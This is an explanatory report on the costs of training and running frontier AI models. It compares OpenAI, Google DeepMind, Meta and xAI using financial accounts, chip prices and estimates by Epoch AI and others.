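Mira Murati, a senior OpenAI executive, wrote in notes from 2022 that the company's most-cited goal was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Nadella and Scott needed that much to justify Microsoft's next investment. OpenAI's projected revenue for the year was under $30 million, but Microsoft still invested eight weeks after ChatGPT's release.

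*The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) describes the terms, based on documents Kahn had seen. After OpenAI's first investors had recovered their capital, Microsoft would receive 75% of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, and then 49% until it had made $92 billion. Other investors and employees would also receive 49%, up to about $150 billion. Once all the caps were reached, the shares would revert to the charity. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) presents the $92 billion as Microsoft's target, but that figure was also the most the contract then allowed, so it is weak evidence of what Microsoft expected. Nadella told the court that the return could as easily have been zero.

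Before the deal closed, Fortune (2023) could not establish whether the $10 billion was all cash. Ten months later, Albergotti (2023) reported in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment* that Microsoft had wired only a fraction of the total, and that a significant portion of the investment was cloud computing, which Microsoft released in stages. According to Storyboard18's *Leaked papers reveal scale of OpenAI’s payments to Microsoft*, a source later told TechCrunch that credits covered most of OpenAI's training costs, while OpenAI paid for inference mainly in cash. None gives an exact split between cash and credits, and the $10 billion should not be read as money OpenAI could spend freely.

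The hardware remained Microsoft's. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft still owned the data centres OpenAI used in 2024.

### The annual bills

Kahn's documents projected that OpenAI would spend $416.45 million on "computing and data" in 2022, $89.31 million on staff and $38.75 million on everything else. Computing and data thus made up 76% of expenses, compared with 59% for cloud computing alone in 2018. (Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026) has Brockman testifying to roughly $30 million for 2017, but the tax returns show that sum a year later.)

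The documents also projected a net loss of $544.5 million, which equals the sum of the three expense lines. Either the calculation mistakenly left out revenue or the expense lines were already net of it. TheWrap's *OpenAI Reportedly Lost $540 Million Developing ChatGPT in 2022* (2023) cites a similar loss from The Information, which may have had the same documents.

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release, so its final run belongs in the 2022 bill. At the price Microsoft later charged OpenAI, the run would account for about 17% of the $416 million. The share would be 10% using the estimated amortized cost, but the rental figure is the fairer comparison because a bill records what a customer pays. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at launch, had an amortized cost of $5 million, or about 1% of the bill. The rest covered experiments, other models, data and serving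 customers.

The documents contain a revenue forecast of $200 million for 2023 but no expenses, so spending that year can only be estimated roughly. An A100 uses 400 watts, or about one kilowatt with the surrounding equipment and cooling, so OpenAI's stated capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 would support about 200,000 A100s. At $1.29 an hour each, the 2022 bill would have covered the rental of about 37,000 for the year. If capacity grew steadily between those two levels, OpenAI used an average of around 120,000 in 2023, which would cost about $1.4 billion at the same rate. The true figure could easily be half or double that, because newer chips were arriving at different prices and part of the 2022 bill was for data.

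On that estimate, GPT-4's final training run would equal about 5% of the 2023 bill, though OpenAI had already paid for it in 2022. A growing share of the money went to serving users. Early in 2023, Altman told Nadella that ChatGPT had reached its capacity limit of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people. Altman had put the computing cost of a chat at "single-digit cents". If each of those 6 million users had one chat a day, serving them for a year would cost between $22 million and $197 million, a range that includes every estimate of the cost of GPT-4's final training run.

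## Google and DeepMind: training on the company's own chips

Google does most of its training on TPUs, accelerators that it designs itself and installs in its own data centres. On that training, it avoids paying a chipmaker's profit and a cloud provider's profit. The list price of the GPUs OpenAI rented on Azure included both, with one going to Nvidia and the other to Microsoft. *TPU v4*, a paper by Google engineers (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023), reports that more than 90% of training at Google ran on TPUs by 2022. Using its own chips saves Google money, but outsiders have no purchase price from which to work out what a model cost.

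### What a TPU costs Google

Google had considered building AI hardware since 2006. In 2013 it realised that its AI plans would require twice as many data centres, according to SemiAnalysis' *Google AI Infrastructure Supremacy*. The first TPU, in 2015, only ran trained models, but later versions could also train them.

Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of a TPU v4 in two ways. First, they took the component and manufacturing costs of Nvidia's H100 and adjusted them for performance and age, which gave about $2,200 per chip. This is too low because it leaves out research and development, the cost of working with the chip company Broadcom on the design, and the added expense of making fewer chips than Nvidia does. Second, they estimated that a GPU of equal performance would have sold for $12,100, which is too high because it includes a supplier's mark-up. They used the geometric mean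 of the two figures, about $5,200, as a compromise.

Servers and networking roughly double that, to $10,400 per chip, compared with $30,600 for an Nvidia A100. The TPU v4 has a peak speed of 275 trillion operations per second, 12% below the A100's, so Google paid about 39% as much as a buyer of A100s for each unit of peak speed. If the chip alone cost $2,200, that figure falls to 16%, and if it cost $12,100, it rises to 91%. Outsiders can be fairly sure that Google saves money, but the saving could be anywhere from about 9% to 84%.

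Google also designed the network that links its chips. Its optical switches use tiny mirrors to steer light between fibres. Jouppi and colleagues put the whole optical network at under 5% of the system's cost. They calculated that a 4,096-chip system using InfiniBand, a standard commercial network, would need 568 switches at $15,000 to $18,000 each, or $8.5 million to $10.2 million excluding network cards. Cottier and colleagues assumed that networking makes up 19% of the cost of a TPU cluster, as it does in Nvidia's designs, so their $10,400 estimate may be somewhat too high.

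The optical switches also reduced the time that expensive chips sat idle. Google could not use a TPU v3 system until technicians had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and every cable. With TPU v4, each rack of 64 chips could start work as soon as it was ready.

### From AlphaGo Zero to Gemini

Google's largest TPU system grew from 256 chips in the second version to 1,024 in the third and 4,096 in the fourth, which entered production in 2020. Epoch AI estimates the training compute and amortized cost of the models Google and DeepMind trained over this period.

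| Model | Published | Training compute | Amortized cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP | $600,000 |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP | $600,000 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $3 million |
| PaLM 2 | May 2023 | 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $5 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $30 million |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $8 million |

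AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, took about 3,800 times as much compute but cost only five times as much. Better hardware explains little of the difference, because at the rate of improvement that Cottier and colleagues assume, a dollar bought only about four times as much computing in 2022 as in 2017. Most of AlphaGo Zero's cost probably went on the chips that played the practice games, which makes it a poor baseline for language models, which train on existing text.

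The later rows are easier to compare with OpenAI's models. DeepMind's Gopher used twice as much compute as GPT-3 at under a third of the estimated cost, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 2.4 times as much as GPT-4 at three-quarters of the estimated cost. The cost comparisons depend heavily on the assumed cost of $5,200 per TPU, so they are not independent evidence that Google trains more cheaply.

Even a published chip count and running time can mislead. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022), a Google paper, describes giving PaLM extra training on 512 TPU v4 chips for about five days. This training used 1.3 billion tokens and added 0.16% to the original computation. Scaling up from those 61,000 chip-hours would give 38 million chip-hours for the original run. But Epoch AI's FLOP figure would imply only 6.3 million if PaLM had run on the same type of chip at 40% of peak speed.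 The extra training reached about 7% of peak, probably because the researchers used very small batches of text.

Running at 40% of its peak speed, one 4,096-chip TPU v4 system could have trained PaLM in 64 days but would have needed three and a half years to train Gemini Ultra. Google therefore trained Ultra on several of these systems, which it calls SuperPods, in more than one data centre. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report, engineers split the model among chips within a SuperPod and had different SuperPods train on different data. With so many chips, they expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two. This happens when a chip gives a wrong answer without reporting an error. Data Center Dynamics reported that the smaller Gemini Pro took only weeks to train and used a fraction of Ultra's resources.

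Google did not publish Ultra's chip count or running time. Training the model in 100 days at 40% of peak would have taken about 53,000 chips, or 13 SuperPods. At $10,400 each, the chips would have cost about $550 million to acquire.

### What Gemini Ultra cost

If the chips ran at 40% of peak, Ultra's final run would have used 126 million chip-hours. The TPU v4 was about two years old by then. Under Cottier and colleagues' depreciation formula, each chip and its share of the cluster had already fallen in value from $10,400 to about $5,500, and lost another 20 cents for every hour of training. Over the whole run, that comes to $25 million. Electricity would add a few million more, bringing the total close to Epoch AI's estimate of $30 million.

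Estimating the rental cost requires an hourly price for a comparable chip. Microsoft's A100 prices, the basis of the rental estimates for GPT-4, can be used here too.

| How the chip-hour is priced | Price per chip-hour | Ultra's final run |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation, if a TPU costs $2,200 | $0.09 | $11 million |
| Depreciation, if a TPU costs $5,200 | $0.20 | $25 million |
| Depreciation, if a TPU costs $12,100 | $0.47 | $60 million |
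| Rental, at OpenAI's price for an A100 | $1.29 | $163 million |
| Rental, at Azure's public three-year price for an A100 | $1.71 | $216 million |

The rental estimates are five to seven times the amortized $30 million. For the frontier models that Cottier and colleagues studied, rental estimates were about twice the amortized estimates on average. The gap is wider for Ultra because its chips were cheap to make and had already lost almost half their value. Google saved less than the full difference because it also pays for buildings and maintenance, which the amortized estimate leaves out.

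The better figure depends on what Google would otherwise have done with the chips. Google rents computing to outside customers, including Anthropic. If it could have rented out every TPU used to train Ultra, the training cost it the lost rent, minus what it would have spent serving those customers. If the TPUs would have sat idle, the amortized estimate is closer. Cottier and colleagues consider their amortized figures for TPU-trained models accurate only to within a factor of five, so Ultra's true amortized cost could be between $6 million and $150 million.

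Cheap hardware also makes salaries a larger share of development cost. Cottier and colleagues estimate that research staff accounted for 49% of Gemini Ultra's cost, the highest share among the four models they studied. They suspect this is an overestimate, because Google credited 941 contributors and many may have done very little.

### DeepMind's accounts before the merger

Google bought DeepMind, a London lab, in 2014 for about $600 million. DeepMind remained a British company and had to file public accounts every year, while Google Brain, a lab within Google, filed none. Google merged the two labs in 2023.

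*Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (Thomson, 2020) reports that DeepMind had revenue of £265.5 million and a loss of £476.6 million in 2019, so its costs were about £740 million. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* puts staff costs that year at £473 million, which leaves roughly £270 million for everything else. In a filing quoted in AIwire's *DeepMind, Google’s AI Unit, Reports Big Loss* (2020), DeepMind attributed the year's increase in costs mainly to "technical infrastructure, staff costs and other related charges", but it did not give an amount for the infrastructure.

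The figures for the last two years before the merger come from DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023).

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from other Alphabet companies | £1,365 million | £1,081 million |
| Administration expenses | £1,254 million | £1,010 million |
| of which staff and related costs | £969 million | £595 million |
| of which everything else | £284 million | £415 million |

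DeepMind's total expenses fell by 19% in 2022, but only because staff costs, which include share awards, fell steeply. All other expenses rose by 46% to £415 million, about $510 million at that year's average exchange rate. DeepMind doesn't itemise these expenses, which could include office costs and consultants as well as computing, so £415 million is the most it could have recorded for computing in 2022. OpenAI's projected bill for computing and data that year was $416 million.

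The accounts do not set a limit on how much computing DeepMind used. At the end of 2022 its information technology equipment had a book value of £1,000, so practically all the machines it trained on belonged to other Alphabet companies. An accounting exemption lets DeepMind omit details of its dealings with those companies, so outsiders can't tell whether Google charged it for all, part or none of the cost of the TPUs. DeepMind's reported energy use for 2022, 9.7 million kilowatt-hours, would cover little large-scale training. At the average power that Jouppi and colleagues measured, the chips in one 4,096-chip TPU v4 system would use about 6 million kilowatt-hours in a year, not counting servers or cooling.

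DeepMind's profits are no more informative, because it sells research services only to other Alphabet companies and charges them its expenses plus a margin, which was 7% in 2022. Its first profit, £43.8 million in 2020, probably came from this kind of internal pricing rather than from a successful product.

The British company's accounts did not expand in scope after the merger, and they cover only part of the merged lab, Google DeepMind. In DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), the directors wrote that the merger had "no impact on the operations of the company" in 2023. Expenses rose to £1,391 million, which the directors attributed to staff costs.

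### Alphabet's capital expenditure

Alphabet, Google's parent company, includes the cost of buying TPUs in its capital expenditure. Its total capital expenditure was $52.5 billion in 2024, according to Beancount's *Alphabet Q4 2025 Earnings* (2026). In its *2024 annual report*, Alphabet said it planned to spend about $75 billion in 2025, but its annual filing for 2025 shows that it spent $91.4 billion. Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Record Spending in Race to Win AI Customers* (2026) reports that the 2026 plan, at up to $185 billion, exceeded spending in the previous three years combined, so the 2023 figure must have been below about $41 billion.

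These sums cover more than Google DeepMind's training. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said about 60% of the investment went on servers and 40% on data centres and networking equipment. If that split held throughout 2025, Alphabet spent about $55 billion on servers. Those servers handle searches, stream videos, run Gemini for its users and serve customers of Google Cloud, which had revenue of $58.7 billion that year. Alphabet gives internal research as only one reason for its spending.

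Google uses even its training chips for much besides building frontier models. Jouppi and colleagues found that large language models such as PaLM accounted for 31% of training on TPU v4 over 30 days in October 2022. Recommendation models, which Google uses for advertising, search ranking and YouTube, accounted for 24%. The share for large language models has probably grown since, because those figures predate ChatGPT.

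Alphabet does not disclose how it divides its computing among Google DeepMind, cloud customers and other AI work, so Epoch AI gives a wide range for the lab. It estimates that Google DeepMind was using the equivalent of 1.0 to 2.5 million H100s in December 2025, for inference as well as research.

Capital expenditure on chips can also fall in a different year from the training they are used for. A run in 2025 may use chips from 2022, whose cost is not in the 2025 figure. Capital expenditure leaves out electricity as well.

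A better guide is a line in Alphabet's accounts called "Alphabet-level activities", which mainly covers shared AI research, including the development of frontier models. Alphabet reported an operating loss on this line of $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.8 billion in 2025. The 2025 loss equals 18% of that year's capital expenditure. The losses include both researchers' pay and computing, which Alphabet does not separate. Across the whole company, research and development expenses rose by $11.8 billion in 2025. Employee pay accounted for $6.9 billion of that increase and depreciation for $2.4 billion.

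## Meta and xAI: buying clusters outright

Meta and xAI, the lab Elon Musk started in 2023, own most of the machines they train on, as Google does. But they train mainly on Nvidia accelerators, which have a market price, so outsiders can estimate their cost more closely than that of Google's TPUs. Part of xAI's spending also appears in audited accounts, because Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired the lab in February 2026 and filed a share prospectus that May.

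### Meta's clusters, 2017 to 2024

Meta had a large research cluster years before ChatGPT. HPCwire's *Facebook Parent Meta’s New AI Supercomputer Will Be ‘World’s Fastest’* (2022) describes a 2017 system of 22,000 V100s that ran 35,000 training jobs a day, so most of those jobs must have been small. Meta's *Introducing the AI Research SuperCluster* (2022) announced a successor, which the company hoped would train models with trillions of parameters. It started with 6,080 A100s, and Meta planned to reach 16,000 in mid-2022, according to insideHPC's *Meta Announces AI Research SuperCluster* (2022). Meta (2023) did not announce that the cluster was complete until May 2023.

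Meta used the SuperCluster to develop its first two generations of Llama language models. The largest Llama 3 model took almost 50 times as much computation to train as the largest Llama 2, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. At 40% of peak speed, all 16,000 of the cluster's A100s could have trained the Llama 2 model in four or five days but would have needed about seven months to train the Llama 3 model.

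In March 2024 Meta (2024) described two new clusters of 24,576 H100s each. Meta wanted to compare two kinds of network at full scale, so it built one cluster with InfiniBand and the other with a network based on Ethernet. It was training Llama 3 on the Ethernet cluster. At first the large clusters achieved between 10% and 90% of the possible network bandwidth, while small clusters achieved over 90% without any tuning. Engineers fixed the problem by changing how the software assigned jobs to machines and routed traffic between them. Late that year Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for its next models.

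| Cluster | Accelerators | Estimated hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 research cluster | 22,000 V100s | $520 million |
| Research SuperCluster, completed 2023 | 16,000 A100s | $490 million |
| Two Llama 3 clusters, 2024 | 49,152 H100s | $1.7 billion |
| Large cluster, late 2024 | 100,000 H100s | $3.5 billion |

These estimates include servers and networking but not buildings. They use Cottier and colleagues' prices for the V100 and A100. For the H100, they use $35,000 per chip, the price implied by Pilz and colleagues' estimate for xAI's cluster. Meta may have paid less because it designs its own servers and buys in bulk.

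A company that owned 100,000 chips in one cluster did not necessarily use them all to train one model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s. Meta never released the model.

### What Llama 3.1 405B cost

Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest Llama 3 model, took 30.84 million H100-hours. On 16,384 GPUs, that is 78 days of continuous training. The often-quoted figure of 39.3 million hours also includes two smaller models, though Notebookcheck attributes all of it to the 405B model.

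The GPU-hours are consistent with the published FLOP count. Dividing 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by 30.84 million GPU-hours gives about 342 trillion operations per second for each GPU, or 35% of an H100's peak. Restarts after failures could explain why this is below the 38% to 43% that Meta reported.

Epoch AI reports that one-year H100 rental contracts fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to just over $2 during 2024. The run would have cost $62 million at $2 and $93 million at $3.

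At $35,000 each, 16,384 GPUs cost $573 million. Under Cottier and colleagues' depreciation formula, new hardware loses 6.8% of its value in 78 days, which makes the amortized hardware cost $39 million. Electricity adds about $2.5 million. If Meta instead spread the purchase price evenly over four years, the hardware cost for those 78 days would be $31 million.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|
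| Amortized cost, four-year life | $33 million |
| Amortized cost, Cottier and colleagues' formula | $42 million |
| Rental cost at $2–3 an hour | $62–93 million |
| Purchase price of the 16,384 GPUs used | $570 million |
| Acquisition cost of the whole 24,576-GPU cluster | $860 million |
| Acquisition cost including building and power supply | about $1.3 billion |

The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate of $53,000 per H100 for the first stage of xAI's cluster. Training Llama took 1.8 times as much computation as GPT-4, but its amortized cost is close to the $40 million estimated for GPT-4 because the H100 provides more computation per dollar than the A100.

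The final run also used very little of Meta's total capacity. In March 2024 Meta aimed to own 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, and that many could have supplied 30.84 million GPU-hours in less than four days.

### How much of Meta's spending was for its AI lab

Meta's capital expenditure pays for its social networks as well as its AI lab, now called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Recommendation models choose posts and advertisements for users, and Meta trains the larger ones on thousands of GPUs. According to Epoch AI, Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to this core business rather than to generative AI. Meta credited AI recommendations with much of its growth in usage and revenue.

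Meta's other stated reason is competition in AI. In 2024 it wrote that leading in AI "means leading investments in hardware infrastructure" and that its long-term aim was artificial general intelligence. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, promised the lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher".

The statement about core business leaves room for a larger lab share than it seems to, because core business also includes spending unrelated to AI. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of capital expenditure goes to AI and 51% to core business, so recommendation models could account for as little as 21% of the total, leaving 49% for generative AI. Epoch AI estimates that the lab used about half of Meta's working AI chips at the end of 2025, but the share could be anywhere from a third to four-fifths.

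Chip counts give a rough estimate of Meta's spending. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips Meta owned rose from the equivalent of about 830,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 2.3 million a year later. The newest hardware xAI installed in 2025 cost about $33,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building and power supply. At that price, Meta's additions in 2025 would have cost about $49 billion. Uncertainty in the chip counts alone gives a range of $27 billion to $71 billion. Meta also had not yet put about a quarter of its chips into service.

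Meta also started using other companies' money and machines. Hyperion, a site in Louisiana, began in December 2024 as Meta's own $10 billion project. By October 2025 it had become a $27 billion joint venture, 80% owned by the investment firm Blue Owl, according to TensorFeed, an unsigned online tracker. Prometheus, another new site, was for a time the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's records. In late 2025 Meta signed contracts to rent computing from CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius. Together these would cost roughly $7–8 billion a year once fully running, but little of the capacity was available before 2026.

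### Colossus

xAI started by renting. In 2024 it trained its Grok 2 model on 20,000 H100s from Oracle, which Epoch AI estimates would cost $350 million a year at $2 an hour. That spring it began converting a former Electrolux building in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre of its own, called Colossus. SpaceX says that the first cluster was running after 122 days.

In August 2024, the largest AI site in Epoch AI's records was a Google data centre that Google DeepMind was using, with the equivalent of 80,000 H100s. A lab that wanted 100,000 H100s in one place would have struggled to rent them at any price.

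Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* and *Colossus 2* track the first site and a second one nearby, using satellite images, permits and company statements.

| Date | Site | Chips running | Power for computing equipment | Estimated cost of site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Colossus 1 | 25,000 H100s | 35 MW | $1.3 billion |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 H100s | 139 MW | $5.3 billion |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s | 278 MW | $10.5 billion |
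| July 2025 | Colossus 1 | The above and 30,000 B200s | 340 MW | $12.9 billion |
| October 2025 | Colossus 2 | 110,000 GB200s | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |

Epoch AI estimates that the 200,000-chip cluster of February 2025 cost $10.5 billion, while Pilz and colleagues estimate $7 billion, excluding the building. The estimates are compatible because computing hardware typically makes up about two-thirds of the total cost, or $7.2 billion of Epoch AI's figure.

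The first stage of Colossus 2 took longer to build than the first stage of the original site. Epoch AI's images show land being cleared there in February 2025, nearly eight months before the first chips appear to have been running. xAI installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi to get power quickly.

### xAI in SpaceX's accounts

SpaceX reports its spending in three segments, one of which is AI. The AI segment combines xAI with the social network X (formerly Twitter), so its figures are upper limits on xAI's spending, except that they exclude equipment xAI had received but not yet paid for.

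| AI segment | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $463 million | $5,633 million | $12,727 million |
| Research and development | $186 million | $1,176 million | $5,064 million |
| Depreciation and amortization | $1,180 million | $1,679 million | $3,568 million |
| Revenue | $2,961 million | $2,620 million | $3,201 million |
| Computing capacity at year end | 0 GW | 0.3 GW | 0.8 GW |

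Capital expenditure in the AI segment rose twelvefold in 2024 and more than doubled in 2025, when it was four times the segment's revenue. It totaled $18.8 billion over the three years. Epoch AI's satellite estimates for the two sites at the end of 2025 add up to $22.0 billion, which agrees well with the accounts given SpaceX's unpaid bills. The audited figure should be lower because it counts equipment only when SpaceX pays for it. At the end of 2025 the whole company owed suppliers $7.1 billion for property and equipment, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. The original cost of the servers and networking equipment on its books rose by $15.8 billion in 2025, more than the AI segment's entire capital expenditure that year.

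The accounts do not list xAI's research compute separately. Epoch AI found in the prospectus that GPU depreciation rose by $1.67 billion from 2024 to 2025, and that spending on infrastructure and cloud computing for research rose by $1.44 billion. The depreciation includes GPUs that served Grok's users. The segment's $5.1 billion of research and development is a rough ceiling for the research compute xAI recorded as an expense in 2025. Most of the $12.7 billion of capital expenditure will appear as depreciation in later years.

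### Owning compared with renting

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and some of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a competitor of xAI. SpaceX says Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after a lower initial rate. The full rate is $15 billion a year, more than the estimated cost of Colossus 1, although the payments also cover part of Colossus 2.

SpaceX described the arrangement as a way to earn money from "unused compute capacity". xAI had more chips than it could use well. ActuIA's *Anthropic rents Colossus 1* cites a utilisation of 11% for Grok training. If that figure is accurate, each unit of training cost xAI 3.6 times as much as it would have at 40%, roughly the level Meta achieved. Saleem, in *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its ‘Mish-Mash’ Of GPUs*, points to the site's mix of three chip types as one reason. When different chips train one model together,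 the faster ones wait for the slower ones at every step. Serving users doesn't require the whole cluster to work in step, so the same hardware could be worth more to Anthropic, which wanted it mainly for inference.

The rental market limited xAI's loss from buying too much, but the timing was lucky. Epoch AI's estimate of $53,000 per H100 for the first stage of Colossus equals two years' rent at the 2023 price of $3 an hour, or three years' rent at $2. By August 2025, three-year contracts had fallen to $1.30 an hour, and an owner renting at that price would have needed more than four and a half years to recover the cost, before paying for electricity. If prices had stayed that low, anyone who had bought H100s expecting to rent them out at 2023 prices would have lost money, but demand from AI labs then pushed prices back up.

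A later contract shows how far prices for newer chips rose. Epoch AI reports that Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026. That is about $11.50 per GPU-hour. The chips are presumably from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The most expensive of these, the GB300, rented for just under $4 an hour on a three-year contract in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that adding 110,000 GB300s to Colossus 2, including the building and power supply, would cost about $9.5 billion. Google's payments would cover that in ten or eleven months, leaving aside running costs.

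Either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their agreement with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can count on less than $4 billion at any time, out of roughly $44 billion in payments at the full rate. If demand fell, Anthropic could leave, and SpaceX would still have the chips and the debt.

Borrowing made ownership more expensive for xAI than for Meta, whose advertising business brings in more than $200 billion a year. In June 2025 xAI borrowed $4 billion at a fixed rate of 12.5%. At that rate, borrowing the full $53,000 for an H100 and its share of the site would cost 76 cents an hour in interest in the first year. In March 2026 SpaceX replaced the debt with a loan at about 4.6%, which would lower the interest to 28 cents an hour. Paying off the old debt and a separate $1 billion loan early cost $739 million in penalties.

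xAI came closest to selling used hardware in November 2025, when a subsidiary sold AI equipment and leased it back. Accounting rules did not treat this as a sale, so SpaceX kept the equipment on its books and recorded $4.5 billion of debt. The price is therefore weak evidence of what another lab would have paid for the chips. Under Cottier and colleagues' formula, three-year-old hardware would be worth 37% of its purchase price, but the 2026 contracts suggest that old chips can earn more than the formula predicts during a shortage.

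Owners also have to power and cool the chips. Epoch AI estimates that working capacity at Colossus 1 fell by about a quarter in September and October 2025, while xAI was replacing cooling equipment. If so, $2.7 billion worth of the site was idle for several weeks. According to Bavto (2026), Musk later said that SpaceX aimed to have far more power and cooling equipment than GPUs, because the GPUs cost so much more.

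Renting can be faster than building if another company has spare capacity. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80 times in early 2026, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Its deal with SpaceX was to provide over 220,000 GPUs within a month. Meta's deal with CoreWeave moved more slowly. Meta signed a $14.2 billion contract in 2025, but Epoch AI calculates that in early 2026 it was still paying at most about a third of the full annual rate.

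## OpenAI in 2024 and 2025: what the accounts show

Unlike Meta and xAI, OpenAI still rented nearly all its machines in 2025, mostly from Microsoft, so its accounts record the cost of computing in the year it used the machines. This makes its research and development expense a closer guide to spending on research compute than any line in Meta's or Alphabet's accounts.

The journalist Ed Zitron published OpenAI's audited figures in his newsletter, *Where's Your Ed At*, in June 2026. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO* that people familiar with the matter had confirmed the figures.

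| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Of which to Microsoft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 6.05 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.0 | 17.2 |
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | |

Research and development costs were 2.5 times as high in 2025 as in 2024. Sales and marketing costs grew fivefold, so the share of total costs that went to research and development fell from 63% to 56%.

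The accounts also show a net loss of $38.5 billion for 2025, but most of that is unrelated to computing. Until OpenAI restructured late that year, its investors held convertible rights instead of ordinary shares. Accounting rules treated these rights as debts, which grew on paper as the company's valuation rose. A source told the Financial Times that this produced a charge of roughly $30 billion, separate from the $34 billion of costs.

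Some of the $34 billion was also not cash. The same source put the 2025 loss at $8 billion after removing the charge and other non-cash expenses, such as employees' shares and computing credits from Microsoft. The operating loss was $20.9 billion, so non-cash expenses may have been about $13 billion. *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025) reports that OpenAI had told investors to expect total spending of only about $22 billion in 2025, and the non-cash expenses would explain the difference. Computing bought with credits still uses machine time, so the recorded expense is a better measure of training compute than the cash spent.

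### How much of the research line was computing

Research and development costs include researchers' pay and shares, training data and overheads as well as computing. Zitron does not separate these, but reports that Microsoft charged $10.59 billion of the total, which he believes most likely refers to training. This is the best available proxy for OpenAI's research compute in 2025, because Microsoft mainly supplies OpenAI with computing. The figure is what OpenAI was charged that year, not what it paid, since it owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of December.

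The other $8.6 billion of the research line had to cover everything else. Paying employees in shares cost the whole company $2.5 billion in the first half of the year, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew*. Training data is a smaller item, with a forecast of $500 million for one year reported in PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*.

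Some of the $8.6 billion may also have gone to other cloud companies. Epoch AI lists Oracle and CoreWeave beside Microsoft as OpenAI's main suppliers by 2026. Microsoft received 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025. If it also supplied 81% of research compute, the total would be about $13 billion. That is probably too high, because cost of revenue normally includes items that no cloud company provides, such as payment processing, so Microsoft's share of the computing alone would have been above 81%. But OpenAI may have relied on new suppliers more for research than for serving users.

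Other evidence suggests a lower figure. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and the roughly even split it found between research and inference would put research compute at about $8 billion. Two comparisons give the total some support. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes that as triple the 2025 amount, which implies about $16.7 billion for 2025. Epoch AI also converted the $16.3 billion into chips at market rental prices. The result was equivalent to 1.64 million H100s at the end of the year, close to the 1.74 million it had derived from OpenAI's power capacity.

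These totals are hard to reconcile with the accounts. Microsoft's charges for research and cost of revenue add up to $16.6 billion, which leaves almost nothing for Oracle and CoreWeave. The charges may include things other than computing, such as Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales, or the press reports may have missed some suppliers.

The split between research and inference spending is also unclear. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts OpenAI's inference costs at $8.4 billion in 2025, more than the entire audited cost of revenue. OpenAI may have recorded the cost of serving some users, perhaps those who don't pay, under another heading. Research compute in 2025 probably cost between $8 billion and $13 billion, and the Microsoft figure of $10.6 billion is near the middle of that range.

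### Where the computing went in 2024

For 2024, OpenAI's investor documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI was charging itself $1 billion a year for two years, so the research compute had cost $2 billion in total. Adding the $3 billion for training brings research compute, in this report's sense, to $5 billion. Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025, allowing for the delay between training and release. AIgazine's *OpenAI Spent $7B on Compute in 2024* reproduces the amounts from Epoch AI's chart.

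| Use | Estimated cost, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Final training run of GPT-4.5 | $400 million |
| Final training runs of other released models | $80 million |
| Experiments, unreleased models and other research | $4.5 billion |
| Inference | $1.8 billion |
| Total | about $6.8 billion |

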